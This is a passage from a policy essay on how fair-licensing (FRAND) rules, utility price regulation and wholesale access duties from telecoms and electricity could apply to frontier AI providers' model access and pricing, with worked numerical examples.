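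### Hold-up and hold-out

Phones from different makers work on the same 4G network because they follow one technical standard. Companies such as Ericsson and Huawei contribute inventions to the standard and often hold patents on them. A patent is standard-essential if a phone maker can't follow the standard without using the patented invention.

Before engineers settle on a standard, patent owners compete to have their inventions included. Suppose one method of encoding the signal saves phone makers $1 per phone compared with the next best. At this stage, its owner can charge at most $1 per phone. Once the makers have designed their chips around the method, switching might cost them another $10 per phone, so the owner could demand up to $11. Economists call this hold-up. To prevent it, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) asks owners of essential patents to promise licences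 on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, and looks for another technology if they refuse.

A phone maker can also take advantage of a patent owner through what lawyers call hold-out. It can read the published patent, build the invention into its phones and refuse to pay until the owner sues. If the court then orders only the royalty it would have owed anyway, the maker has lost little by waiting. The owner may also have to sue in many countries, and Verdict reported that the UK Supreme Court thought this would be too expensive for smaller patent companies.

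Hold-up is the greater danger when customers use a model through an API. A downstream firm that has built its tests, instructions and customer contracts around one model is in much the same position as the phone maker with its chips. Hold-out is rarely a problem, because the provider can stop answering a customer's requests. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, let the company suspend a customer that fails to pay. FRAND rules for API access can therefore favour the customer more than patent rules do.

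### How courts calculate a royalty

Courts have two main methods, and two judges applied them to similar evidence in 2017 with very different results.

In *Unwired Planet v. Huawei*, the English judge Mr Justice Birss relied on comparable licences. Unwired Planet had bought its patents from Ericsson, so he started with what phone makers paid Ericsson. He valued Ericsson's 4G patents at 0.80% of a phone's price and Unwired Planet's at about 7.7% of that, which gives a royalty of 0.062%, or about 19 cents on a $300 phone.

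The other method, called top-down, starts with a total royalty for all the patents in the standard and divides it among their owners. If the total is 6% of a phone's price and a company owns 5% of the essential patents, the company gets 0.3% of the price. Birss considered this method unreliable and, according to Bird & Bird, used it only as a cross-check. His rate implied a total royalty of 8.8% of the price of a 4G phone.

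In *TCL v. Ericsson*, the American judge James Selna began with the top-down method and then looked at Ericsson's licences to "similarly situated" firms, as Cleary Gottlieb's *TCL v. Ericsson* (2018) explains. He rejected both sides' calculations. Essential Patent Blog's *Judge Selna determines FRAND rate, enters contract type injunction* (2018) adds that he found Ericsson's offers were not FRAND but that the company had not broken its promise. He set Ericsson's 4G rate at 0.45% in the United States and about 0.31% elsewhere, below the 0.80% that Birss had found for the same company.

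Some of the gap comes from choices that look minor. Selna worked out what other licensees paid as a percentage of retail prices and applied that percentage to TCL's wholesale prices. If a phone sells for $200 in shops and $150 wholesale, a 1% royalty falls from $2 to $1.50. A top-down method that only counts patents also gives a trivial patent the same value as a brilliant one. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 2019 because Ericsson had a right to a jury, Vary explains in *TCL v Ericsson overturned on appeal*, so it never decided whether Selna's arithmetic was correct.

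In 2020 the UK Supreme Court confirmed in Huawei's case that English judges can ban a company's infringing sales in Britain unless it accepts a worldwide licence, according to Taylor Wessing's *Supreme Court decision in Unwired Planet v Huawei and Conversant v Huawei* (2020). The court also ruled that the non-discrimination part of FRAND did not entitle Huawei to the lower rate Samsung had paid Unwired Planet. Slaughter and May explain that a licensee that signs when the patent owner needs cash quickly may pay less than later licensees.

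Court-set royalties have not become more predictable since. In May 2025 the English Court of Appeal raised what Apple owed Unwired Planet and its sister companies for a worldwide licence from about $56 million to $502 million. Apple took the case to the Supreme Court. The European Commission had proposed a public register of essential patents and an official procedure for estimating FRAND rates, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the plan because it saw no prospect of agreement.

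Countries also disagreed over whose courts should decide. In July 2025, arbitrators under World Trade Organization rules found that China had broken its obligations by letting its courts forbid patent owners to sue abroad. If a closed group had members in both China and the United States, its treaty would have to name one body to settle prices. Otherwise, each government could send customers to its own courts.

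The interim licence is a more useful development for AI. In February 2025 the Court of Appeal held that a willing patent owner in Ericsson's position would grant Lenovo a temporary licence while the courts settled the final terms. That autumn a European patent court in Mannheim ordered Amazon not to seek a similar licence from another patent owner through the English courts. A regulator could avoid such conflicts within a single licensing system. It could require a provider to keep serving a customer during a price dispute, while the customer pays the undisputed part of the bill and deposits the rest with a third party. API customers need this more than phone makers do, since a phone maker can keep using a patented invention during a dispute.

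### What a provider would be licensing

A downstream firm usually wants to use a model through an API, so fair terms would have to cover much more than the price. Anthropic can end a standard contract for any reason on 30 days' notice and raise its published prices on the same notice. It can suspend service if supplying the customer would cause "a material increase in the cost". It excludes liability for lost profits and limits most other damages to the customer's last 12 months of fees. These terms are normal for software, and a customer with good alternatives might accept them. In a closed group, they would let a provider raise its price after the customer had become dependent on it, which FRAND is supposed to prevent.

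Disputes go to private arbitration, and comparable licences help only if the person setting the rate can see them. Providers would therefore have to file their contracts with the regulator.

The patent analogy also fails in two ways. First, courts enforce Ericsson's promise to ETSI as a contract, but no AI provider has promised FRAND access to its models. A government could make that promise a condition of the licence, but it would have to define FRAND terms itself instead of asking what the parties had intended. Second, there is no fixed standard to which hundreds of companies contribute, so there is no total royalty to divide. A contract-review product may run on one provider's model, and that provider would claim the whole amount.

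Models also change much faster than phone standards. Phone makers used 4G for well over a decade, and a licence was still a useful guide to a fair price a few years after it was signed. Token prices have fallen so quickly that an old contract for model access is little help in setting a fair price now.

The largest difference from patent licensing is that computing power is scarce. Letting one more company use a patent takes nothing away from existing licensees, so a court usually only has to set a royalty. Every API request, however, uses chips. A fair price helps a customer little if it has to wait a minute for each answer, so the order would also have to specify capacity, speed and model version.

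A customer might instead want to host the model on its own computers or adapt it. This is closer to a patent licence in that the customer supplies the chips. A FRAND fee could be a share of hosting revenue or a charge per token, with audits to stop the customer from underreporting its use.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, are a possible starting point for licensing model weights (a model's parameters), although they do not mention weights. Customers may install certain OpenAI software on their own systems, but may not modify it or pass it on, and must delete it when the contract ends. A licence to host a model could copy these terms, but a licence to adapt it would have to allow changes.

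But nobody could be sure that a customer had deleted every copy of the weights. A patent is already public, so licensing it only removes the threat of a lawsuit. Licensing weights means disclosing a secret, and if a court ordered a provider to hand them over and the order was overturned on appeal, the secrecy could not be restored. Zapata Sevilla also notes doubts about whether intellectual property law protects AI models. If it does not, providers would have to depend on contracts and secrecy. Given these problems and the security risks, a duty to license weights should go no further than approved data centres, and API access will be enough for most customers.

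Patents and safety techniques that licensed providers share with one another fit the FRAND model best. Suppose the licensing authority requires every provider to block requests for help with biological weapons, and only one provider's patented method is accurate enough. The others must use that method or lose their licences, so its owner could charge them almost anything. Before imposing such a requirement, the authority should get the owner to promise to license the method on FRAND terms, as ETSI tries to do with patents needed for its standards.

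A reasonable price for safety techniques may be zero or a modest flat fee. The public benefits when every provider uses the best method, and a charge per token would give providers a reason to use it less. If a method was expensive to develop, the authority could pay for it from licence fees.

### What happened when AT&T had to license its patents

In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. It accused them of monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T's research, lobbied against a break-up, and the parties settled in 1956. The settlement required AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

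In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues measured whether other companies then invented more. They counted how often later patents cited the Bell patents, since inventors must cite earlier patents even when those patents are free to use. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by publication year, technical field and number of citations before 1949.

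The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955, when the likely settlement was becoming known, until 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents about 17% more than they would have without the decree. The effect was small in absolute terms, adding 0.020 citations per patent each year to an expected 0.115. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with about 6% from everyone else.

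The decree gave no free licences to General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had licensing agreements with Bell. Their citations did not rise, and neither did those of a fourth company with a similar arrangement. This makes it more likely that the decree, rather than a general boom in electronics, caused the increase.

The researchers found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. A company could now use Bell's patents to make a better telephone, but Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's phones. The gains came in industries where Bell supplied technology but did not compete. The published version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) reached the same conclusion about where the gains appeared.

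This suggests that a licence to use a frontier model will help downstream firms least where the provider also controls their route to customers. A travel service with a fair API price, for example, could still fail if the provider's assistant sent travellers elsewhere. Licensing alone might still work better for coding tools than it did for telephone equipment, because Bell's own companies were the main buyers of that equipment, while a coding tool can sell to thousands of businesses that no AI provider owns.

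The study is weaker evidence about how a duty would affect investment in new models. The free licences covered inventions Bell had already made, so they could not have discouraged Bell from making them. Bell kept up its research afterwards, but regulators set its prices to give it a return on its investment, which protected it from much of the risk an AI provider faces.

The 17% is also an estimate of the effect of free licences, and FRAND licences are not free. Bell could charge reasonable royalties for patents published after the decree, and its rates hardly changed. An earlier episode is better evidence on paid licences. In 1952 Bell offered its transistor patents to any company for a $25,000 advance on royalties and held a nine-day course on how to make transistors. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that inventions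 building on those patents then rose sharply. Bell's cut in the royalty from 5% to 2% of the selling price in 1953 produced no further increase.

Open licensing and technical help apparently mattered more than the exact royalty rate. That is encouraging for a regulator who can't calculate a perfect price, although a 5% royalty is tiny compared with what some downstream firms pay to use models. It also suggests that a provider sharing a safety technique should have to send engineers to explain it, because a written description may leave out what the other providers need.

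### Terms that forbid competition

Providers' current contracts restrict what customers may build. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, or to resell access without approval. OpenAI's services agreement has a narrower restriction, which bans using outputs to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. Its older *Business Terms* allowed customers to use outputs to train models that sort or classify data, provided they did not distribute those models, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

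It is reasonable for a licence to ban customers from using a model's answers to train a rival general-purpose model. Suppose a provider spends $1 billion developing a model, and another company can reproduce much of its ability by training on $5 million worth of answers. No price that ordinary customers could afford would let the provider recover its investment from the copier. The ban would also limit distillation by companies without a licence.

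The same argument doesn't justify banning every model trained on a frontier model's outputs. If an insurer uses a frontier model to label 50,000 claims and then trains a small model to sort the rest, the provider loses some sales, but the small model cannot replace the frontier one. A regulator could limit the ban to general-purpose models, or to models above a stated level of capability. The insurer should also be allowed to sell its small model, which OpenAI's older terms did not permit.

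Anthropic's ban on competing products is much harder to defend. Read literally, it covers Cursor, which competes with Claude Code. Anthropic supplies Cursor anyway, so it either interprets the clause more narrowly or has approved the use. But the clause still gives Anthropic a reason to stop supplying Cursor. If Anthropic reasonably believes a customer is breaking the clause, it may suspend that customer without the 30 days' notice it must give to end a contract for convenience.

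The contract-review company could even break the rule without changing its product. It might build the product when no provider sells legal software, then become a competitor two years later when its provider launches some. If the provider could then refuse supply, it would avoid the duty to serve when it had the most incentive to harm a rival. A company that has made a FRAND promise cannot refuse a licence because the applicant is a competitor. Ericsson and Huawei sell competing network equipment, for example, and each must still offer the other a licence to its essential patents.

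### Three customers and three prices

Suppose three companies use the same model in the same service tier. A contract-review company pays $9 per million tokens, a hospital group pays $7 and a coding-tool company pays $5. The contract-review company can leave at any time, while the other two have promised to buy a minimum amount. These commitments let the provider rent chips on cheaper long-term contracts, which saves it $0.50 per million tokens when serving the hospital group and $1.50 when serving the coding-tool company.

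| Customer | Price paid | Saving from its commitment | Price with the saving added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract-review company | $9.00 | $0.00 | $9.00 |
| Hospital group | $7.00 | $0.50 | $7.50 |
| Coding tool | $5.00 | $1.50 | $6.50 |

The commitments account for $1.50 of the $4 gap between the highest and lowest prices, so the provider still has to explain $2.50. It also has to explain $1.50 of the $2 gap between the contract-review company and the hospital group. The regulator should base its allowance for a commitment on what the commitment actually saves the provider. If it accepted whatever discount the provider chose to give, the provider could justify any gap this way.

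Perhaps the coding tool sends much of its work at night, when chips would otherwise be idle, which saves another $0.70 and leaves $1.80 to explain. The provider's explanation that the coding tool signed early, when the model had few customers, might satisfy an English court, as it did with Samsung. If the provider owns part of the coding tool, the regulator should be much more suspicious.

Suppose the provider cannot explain the $1.80. Under a strict rule, the contract-review company could demand the coding tool's terms, adjusted for the cost savings, and its price would fall to $7.20. But every special discount would then spread to other customers, so the provider would offer fewer. Under the looser English approach, the contract-review company would keep paying $9 unless it could show that $9 was itself unfair.

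Comparable contracts cannot show what price is fair if the whole group charges too much. Suppose serving a customer with no commitment costs the provider $4 per million tokens, including a normal return. All three customers are then overpaying, even the coding tool, and a court that looked only at their contracts would use the inflated prices as its benchmark. A regulator has to examine the provider's costs to find the $4 figure.

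## Setting a regulated price for model use

Regulators of electricity, gas and telephone companies have worked out costs of this kind for more than a century. Under cost-of-service regulation, they begin with the total a company needs to collect in a year, called its revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating cost covers what the company uses up within the year, such as salaries, electricity and rented chips. The rate base is the approved investment that customers have not yet paid back, and depreciation is the part they pay back this year. The allowed return compensates lenders and shareholders for the money still tied up. The regulator calculates the price by dividing the revenue requirement by expected sales, as American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* explains.

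The Supreme Court has limited how low American regulators can set the return for investors in a regulated company. In *Hope Natural Gas* (1944), it said that they should earn about as much as they could from other businesses of similar risk, and enough for the company to raise new capital.

### How long a model lasts

Suppose a provider has just spent $20 billion developing a model and has operating costs of $4 billion a year. The regulator allows a 12% return and expects customers to buy 2,000 trillion tokens in the first year. The price then depends on how many years the regulator spreads the development cost over.

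| First year | Two-year life | Four-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Depreciation | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Return (12% of $20 billion) | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Revenue requirement | $16.4 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $8.20 | $5.70 |

Doubling the allowed return to 24% would add only $1.20 to the two-year price, less than half the difference that the model's life makes. In electricity regulation, by contrast, power lines that cost $20 billion and last 40 years depreciate by $0.5 billion a year. Misjudging their life by a few years hardly affects the price, so the parties argue mainly about the return.

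The regulator would have to estimate how long a frontier model will stay in use. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, but a provider may build several releases on one pretraining run, and some customers stay with an old model because they have already tested it. If the regulator spreads the $20 billion over four years and customers leave after two, they will have paid back only half. Utilities call the remaining $10 billion a stranded cost. Investors could absorb it, but they would want a higher return on the next model. The regulator could instead add it to the rate base of the next $20 billion model. If customers had to pay off both over two years, the new model would cost $11.30 per million tokens instead of $8.20, and a rival with no stranded costs could undercut it.

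Spreading the cost evenly over the years also works badly for models. Suppose a newer release takes most of the customers in the second year, and the old model sells only 500 trillion tokens and costs $1 billion to run. With $10 billion of depreciation still to collect, the formula gives a price of $24.40, about three times the first year's price, even though the model is no longer the best. The regulator could instead spread the $20 billion according to expected use, with four-fifths falling in the first year. The price would then be $11.20 in the first year and $10.96 in the second. This is more sensible, but the regulator would have to forecast two years of sales before the model launched.

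Published accounts would be of limited help in setting the price. American accounting rules make companies count most research spending as a cost in the year they spend it, so a trained model may not appear in the accounts as an asset. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), but Lorica (*Anthropic’s IPO*, 2026) points out that Anthropic's figures include training new models as well as answering requests. A regulator would have to separate the two, then decide how to treat models that the provider trained before the licence took effect. If earlier customers have already paid for such a model, including it in the rate base would charge for it twice.

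Sales forecasts can be just as wrong. In the two-year example, suppose running the model always costs $2 per million tokens. If customers buy 3,000 trillion tokens instead of 2,000 trillion, the provider collects $6.2 billion more than it needs. If they buy only 1,000 trillion, the price would have to rise to $14.40, which would drive away more customers. Electricity companies are struggling with such forecasts now because of AI. AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, cut its forecast of new demand from roughly 30 gigawatts to about 13, according to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*. Large new data centres there must sign 12-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it.

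An AI regulator might want similar commitments from a provider's largest customers. Anthropic expects about $448 billion of its spending commitments to fall due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). If the regulator had approved that spending and the largest customers then left, smaller customers would be paying for unused chips.

### Which costs customers should pay for

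Training runs sometimes fail. If a provider spends $5 billion on each of four runs and one produces nothing useful, a regulator that counts only the successes will let it recover $15 billion of the $20 billion. Investors who expect this will ask for a higher return. But if the regulator counts all four runs, the provider has less reason to stop a bad run early.

Utility regulators usually ask whether spending was prudent when the company decided on it, but some are stricter. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania exclude the cost of cancelled nuclear plants from customers' rates even though planning them had been reasonable. For AI, the prudence test is probably better, combined with a requirement to report failing training runs promptly. *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* argues from theory that refusing to count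 some capital spending can in some cases lead a utility to overinvest.

A regulator has no natural way to divide the cost of research among the models that benefit from it. Suppose $6 billion of research supports a small, cheap model and a frontier model, and the small one sells 90% of the tokens. Dividing by tokens would assign $5.4 billion to the small model and make it uncompetitive. Dividing by revenue is circular, because revenue depends on the prices the regulator is trying to set. Dividing by computing time is better but still arbitrary. The provider will want to assign as much of the research cost as possible to whatever faces the least competition. The World Bank similarly warns that telephone companies could overcharge for monopoly services to subsidise competitive ones.

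Purchases from part-owners need separate scrutiny because a supplier that owns part of a provider may gain from an inflated bill that the provider's customers pay. Amazon is Anthropic's largest supplier of computing power and committed up to $25 billion more in equity in April 2026, according to InterCapital. If half of the $4 billion operating cost went to a part-owner that charged 25% above market prices, customers would pay an extra 20 cents per million tokens.

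Regulators faced this problem with the Bell companies' purchases from Western Electric. In 1930 the Supreme Court required findings on Western Electric's costs and profits before it would accept the prices paid. For AI providers, the regulator could apply a rule to any supplier with a substantial stake in the provider, and allow only the market price of what that supplier sells. The rule should not depend on voting control, because a supplier's stake may carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

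The regulated price also depends on who pays for free use. Suppose the provider also gives away 500 trillion tokens through its chat application, at a cost of $1 billion. If API customers cover that cost, their price rises from $8.20 to $8.70. But free users also benefit from the $20 billion model. If the regulator divides all the costs by all the tokens, the price is $6.96, and the provider has to find about $3.5 billion for its free service from advertising, subscriptions or its shareholders. The second method seems fairer to API customers that compete with the provider's free chatbot, such as a contract-review company.

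The token is an unreliable unit for setting prices. Suppose a provider replaces a model that costs $8.20 per million tokens with one that costs $5.70, a 30% cut. If the old model needed 10,000 tokens to review a contract and the new one needs 25,000, the price of each review rises from 8.2 cents to 14.25 cents. Customers may still be better off if the new model also catches more errors. A regulator could instead price a fixed set of common tasks, but it would have to keep some of them secret so that providers did not train their models specifically for those tasks.

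### The reward for spending more

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that regulating a company's return encourages it to invest too much. Suppose a provider's investors would accept a 9% return and the regulator allows 12%. Each extra $1 billion in the rate base then brings shareholders $30 million a year more than they need, while the provider recovers salaries and other operating costs without profit.

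Suppose the provider can improve its next model either by spending $5 billion more on training or by paying researchers $200 million to find a more efficient method. The training run would add $150 million a year to profit at first, while the research would add nothing to profit. If the training run has a two-year life, customers would pay $3.1 billion for it in the first year, compared with $200 million for the research.

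Averch and Johnson expressed the bias as a discount on capital. If *r* is what capital really costs and *s* is the higher return that the regulator allows, the company acts as if capital costs

*r* − *λ*(*s* − *r*)/(1 − *λ*)

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the limit on profit constrains the company. With *r* at 9%, *s* at 12% and *λ* at one half, the result is 6%. The company would then build a $1 billion data centre that saves $70 million a year, although the money costs $90 million a year. The bias disappears if the allowed return equals the cost of capital. A regulator that sets the return too low will get too little investment instead.

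For a closed group, this bias works against the reason for licensing, because an authority worried about ever-larger training runs would be rewarding providers for making them larger. Providers would also have a reason to buy data centres even when renting would be cheaper, since rent earns no return.

Several studies in the 1970s tested for the bias in electric utilities. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, compared a cross-section of power plants and reported that the data strongly confirmed it. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists three more studies that found it, by Spann, Petersen and Cowing. However, William Boyes found no such effect in 1976.

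The theory also assumes that regulators constantly hold the company to its allowed return. The economist Paul Joskow observed in 1974 that regulators mostly acted when a company asked to raise prices. A company whose costs were falling could leave its prices alone and keep the savings, so it had good reason to be efficient. Frontier providers' costs usually fall, so a passive regulator might never hold a hearing. The providers would then have less reason to overspend on capital, but customers would see little of the savings.

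### Price caps when costs fall quickly

A price cap builds in this delay deliberately, so the company keeps whatever it saves until the next review. Britain introduced one for British Telecom in 1984. The number of American state commissions using price caps for large telephone companies rose from four in 1990 to 37 in 1999, according to Abel (2000), *The Performance of the State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*.

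In the usual formula, a company may raise its prices each year by inflation minus a number called X. Sappington (2000), in *Price Regulation and Incentives*, explains how to choose X. Suppose productivity in the regulated industry can grow by 4% a year, against 3% in the rest of the economy, and the prices of what the industry buys rise by 0.5%, against 1.5% elsewhere. The industry has an advantage of one percentage point on each count, so X is 2. If inflation is 3%, the company may raise its prices by 1%. Regulators sometimes add a "stretch factor" to X because they expect a company to become more efficient once it can keep its savings. AT&T's in 1989 was half a percentage point.

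For American telephone companies, X was typically about 3, so an error of one point made little difference over a year or two. Suppose the regulator of an AI provider expects much faster progress and sets X at 30. With 3% inflation, the ceiling falls by 27%, from $8.20 to $5.99. If the provider's costs halve to $4.10 in the same year, it makes $3.8 billion more than it needs on 2,000 trillion tokens. If its costs fall by only 10%, it loses $2.8 billion. If costs halved every year, the ceiling would be about three times the cost of supply after three years.

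Past data would be a poor guide to X, the efficiency factor in a price cap. Lorica calculates that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A regulator that treated the whole 2025 bill as a current cost would have told the company to charge two and a half times as much, just to pay for computing. The company was making an operating profit little more than a year later.

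Companies cut costs only if they expect to keep the savings, so the regulator would weaken that incentive by correcting X whenever it turned out to be wrong. Britain raised British Telecom's X from 4.5 to 6.25 in 1991, although the old figure was supposed to last until at least 1992. Sappington warns that a price cap loses much of its advantage over cost-of-service regulation if companies expect such changes.

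Caps usually apply to the average price of a group of services, so a provider could offset a price increase on one service with a cut on another. Suppose it earns equal revenue from a small model, which competes with open-weight models, and a frontier model, which has few substitutes. It could cut the small model's price by 20%, raise the frontier model's by 20%, and still comply with the cap. Britain's telephone regulator set different limits on the services British Telecom sold to other phone companies, depending on how much competition each faced. It limited annual price increases to inflation minus 8 percentage points for the least competitive services and to inflation for those likely to face competition soon. Competitive services had no price control, and new services also started without a cap. A similar exemption for new AI models would be a large loophole, because a provider can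 easily give a modified model a new name.

### Separate prices, shared prices and shared profits

If each licensed provider has a price ceiling based on its own costs, an inefficient provider can charge more than an efficient one. A single ceiling for the group rewards efficiency, but it can ruin a provider whose costs are high for a good reason, such as a better model.

American gas regulation shows the practical difficulties of basing prices on each company's costs and of setting common ceilings. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Power Commission had to regulate natural gas producers' prices. The commission tried to calculate each producer's costs, but admitted in 1960 that even with three times the staff it would not catch up until 2043. It then switched to common price ceilings for whole producing areas, and many economists blame low ceilings for the gas shortages of the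 1970s. A regulator of three AI providers could handle three sets of accounts, but it could still set price ceilings too low.

Benchmark regulation, also called yardstick regulation, bases each company's price ceiling on the other companies' costs. If three providers have costs of $6, $8 and $10 per million tokens, and each ceiling is the average of the other two providers' costs, the ceilings are $9, $8 and $7. No provider can raise its own ceiling by overspending, and the $6 provider can earn $3 per million tokens. But the $10 provider loses at least $3 per million tokens, and Sappington notes that this method is unfair to companies that work in different conditions. All three providers would also gain if they all reported higher costs, which is easier to coordinate in a small group.

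Chile set telephone prices based on the costs of a hypothetical efficient company, so it didn't have to rely on rivals. Under this method, if a newcomer could now reproduce last year's frontier model for a tenth of the original cost, the regulated price would be too low for the original developer to recover its money, and no one would want to develop a new model first.

Profit sharing divides a company's earnings after the year ends. In a typical plan Sappington describes, the target return is 12% and the company keeps everything it earns between 10% and 14%. It keeps half of what it earns between 14% and 16%, and returns the other half and everything above 16% to customers. Customers also bear part of any shortfall below 10%. A provider that earned 18% on its $20 billion, or $3.6 billion, would keep $3 billion and return $0.6 billion, about 30 cents per million tokens.

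This protects customers from a badly chosen X, but the regulator still has to measure profit, which depends on the model's assumed life. At a price of $8.20, the provider in the earlier example earns exactly 12% if its model lasts two years. If the model lasts four, the same revenue gives it a 37% return, and it owes its customers $4.4 billion.

The regulator could also let providers choose between plans. In 1995 and 1996, American regulators let regional telephone companies choose whether to cut the prices they charged long-distance companies by 4.0%, 4.7% or 5.3% a year, after inflation. A company that chose a larger cut could keep more of its profit, and one that chose 5.3% didn't have to share any. AI providers know far more than a regulator about how fast their costs will fall, and a provider that expected its costs to fall quickly would have a reason to choose a plan with larger cuts.

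### What price regulation has achieved

Until 1962 most economists assumed that utility regulation lowered prices. That year George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested this for electricity. About a third of American states did not regulate electricity prices in the early 1920s, so Stigler and Friedland could compare states with and without regulation. After they allowed for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and access to cheap hydroelectric power, the difference in price was under 5% and statistically weak.

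That figure was small partly because of two mistakes. Sam Peltzman reran the main regressions on the original data and explains in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that Stigler and Friedland coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1 and used common logarithms instead of natural ones. The corrected figures imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. But the estimate is still statistically weak, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit or none.

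Peltzman describes a 1972 survey by William Jordan, who found that regulation had little effect on monopolies but typically raised prices where companies would otherwise have competed, as in transport. Frontier providers were cutting prices to win customers from one another in late 2026, so they resemble Jordan's transport companies more than a local electricity monopoly. A price rule for them should therefore set only a maximum. Some telephone price caps also limited how far companies could cut prices, and an AI regulator should avoid copying that.

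The evidence on telephone price caps is more recent, and Abel reviewed the main studies. Timothy Tardiff and William Taylor used data from 48 states and the District of Columbia for 1980 to 1991, leaving out the three years after the break-up of AT&T. They found that price caps had no clear effect on local or short-distance toll prices. Chunrong Ai and Sappington studied 1990 to 1995, controlling for competition and the state of the economy. They found that local prices for households were 7.6% lower under price caps than under cost-of-service regulation, but business prices were no different. Abel studied 1994 to 1997 and found reductions of 3.7% for households and 2.3% for businesses.

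Even these modest effects may not come from the cap. States often granted price caps as part of a bargain in which a company may have promised to hold down household bills. The studies also mainly compare one kind of regulation with another, so they cannot show what prices would have been with no control.

Competition seems to have lowered telephone prices more than price caps did. Larry Blank, David Kaserman and John Mayo compared the price of a five-minute daytime call over three distances in 48 states in 1991. They found no significant effect from price caps, but prices were 7.8% to 10.4% lower where the regional telephone company had competitors. Susan Edelman found that AT&T's price cap had no effect on its interstate long-distance rates between 1989 and 1995. She attributed much of the fall in those rates to new technology and to rules that gave AT&T's rivals equal access to local networks.

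Abel also found that price caps were associated with higher productivity, more modern networks and fewer new competitors. The results for quality were mixed, with fewer complaints but longer repair times. The drop in new competitors matters less for a closed group, which already excludes them. The effect on quality matters more, because an AI provider can save money by quietly running a cheaper version of its model.

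### When a limit could work

A ceiling based on costs would not have restrained prices in the market of 2023 to 2025. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's list price for input fell by an average of about 73% a year. If a regulator had set a ceiling at the current price and taken a year to put it into effect, the ceiling would have been nearly four times the new price. It might also have given providers a convenient price to settle on.

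A price ceiling can also be too low, particularly when chips are scarce. If a provider has to buy computing power at short notice and serving another million tokens costs $10, a ceiling of $8.20 means it loses $1.80 on each additional million tokens. The provider would ration access or let service deteriorate. A regulator could permit a temporary surcharge for such purchases if the provider showed the invoices and did not buy from a company that owned part of it.

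Cost-based limits become more practical if licensing slows the industry. Suppose the authority restricts the size of training runs, providers release a major model every three years, and open-weight models fall well behind. The regulator could then observe how long models last, and year-old accounts would still be informative. Customers would also need protection most under these conditions, because providers would have less reason to undercut one another.

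In a fast-moving market, the regulator could start by barring providers from raising a model's price while it remains on sale and requiring them to keep it on sale for a fixed period, perhaps two years. This rule would require no cost data, and it would stop a provider from charging more once a customer had built its product around the model. It would not limit the launch price, which a provider might set higher to allow for later increases in its costs.

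The regulator could address excessive launch prices by applying the lifetime profit test described earlier to each generation of models once its sales had ended. By then it would know how long the models had lasted and how many tokens customers had bought. If the provider had to return half of any excess profit to customers in proportion to their spending, it would still have a reason to cut costs. But customers would wait two years for the money, too late for a downstream firm that the high price had driven out of business.

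## Requiring wholesale access for firms that build on the models

A ceiling on token prices limits what a provider can charge its customers, but some of those customers are also its competitors. A company that sells a coding tool may buy access to a model from a provider that sells its own coding tool, so the provider controls its rival's largest cost. Telephone regulators have dealt with this problem since the 1990s, mainly through wholesale access duties. How well such a duty works depends on what the rival is allowed to buy and how the regulator prices it.

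### Four kinds of access

Suppose a provider sells a coding product for $100 a month. For each subscriber, it spends $20 on running the model and $30 on downstream costs such as software, customer support and marketing. The other $50 covers model development and any cartel rent. A regulator could let a new competitor buy any of four things.

| What the entrant buys | What it can do | What the provider still controls |
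|---|---|---|
| The finished product, for resale | Set its own price and handle sales, billing and support | The product's features, quality and speed |
| API access | Build a rival product | Model versions, speed, usage limits and safety rules |
| Reserved computing capacity | Build a rival product and decide which of its users get priority | Model versions, safety rules and whether to renew the reservation |
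| The right to have another company host the model | Choose who runs the model, on which chips and at what speed | Updates, permitted uses and the licence fee |

A reseller can compete over only a small part of the price. If it takes over billing and support that cost the provider $10, it might buy the product for $90 and try to do those jobs for less. API access opens $30 of the price to competition. Reserved capacity opens no more than that, but it protects the entrant from queues and usage limits that the provider can use against it.

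Hosting also allows competition over the $20, because a host with better chips or cheaper electricity might run the model for $14. Narechania and Sitaraman distinguish APIs from model hubs, where developers can often download a model and modify it. Compulsory hosting would fall between the two, since the host would hold the parameters but its customers would not. Hosting is also the riskiest option for security. Both hosting and resale put another company between the provider and the people using its model.

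None of these forms of access brings competition to the remaining $50. That part of the price can fall only if the entrant uses a different model or the regulator caps what the provider may charge for this one.

### Two rules for the wholesale price

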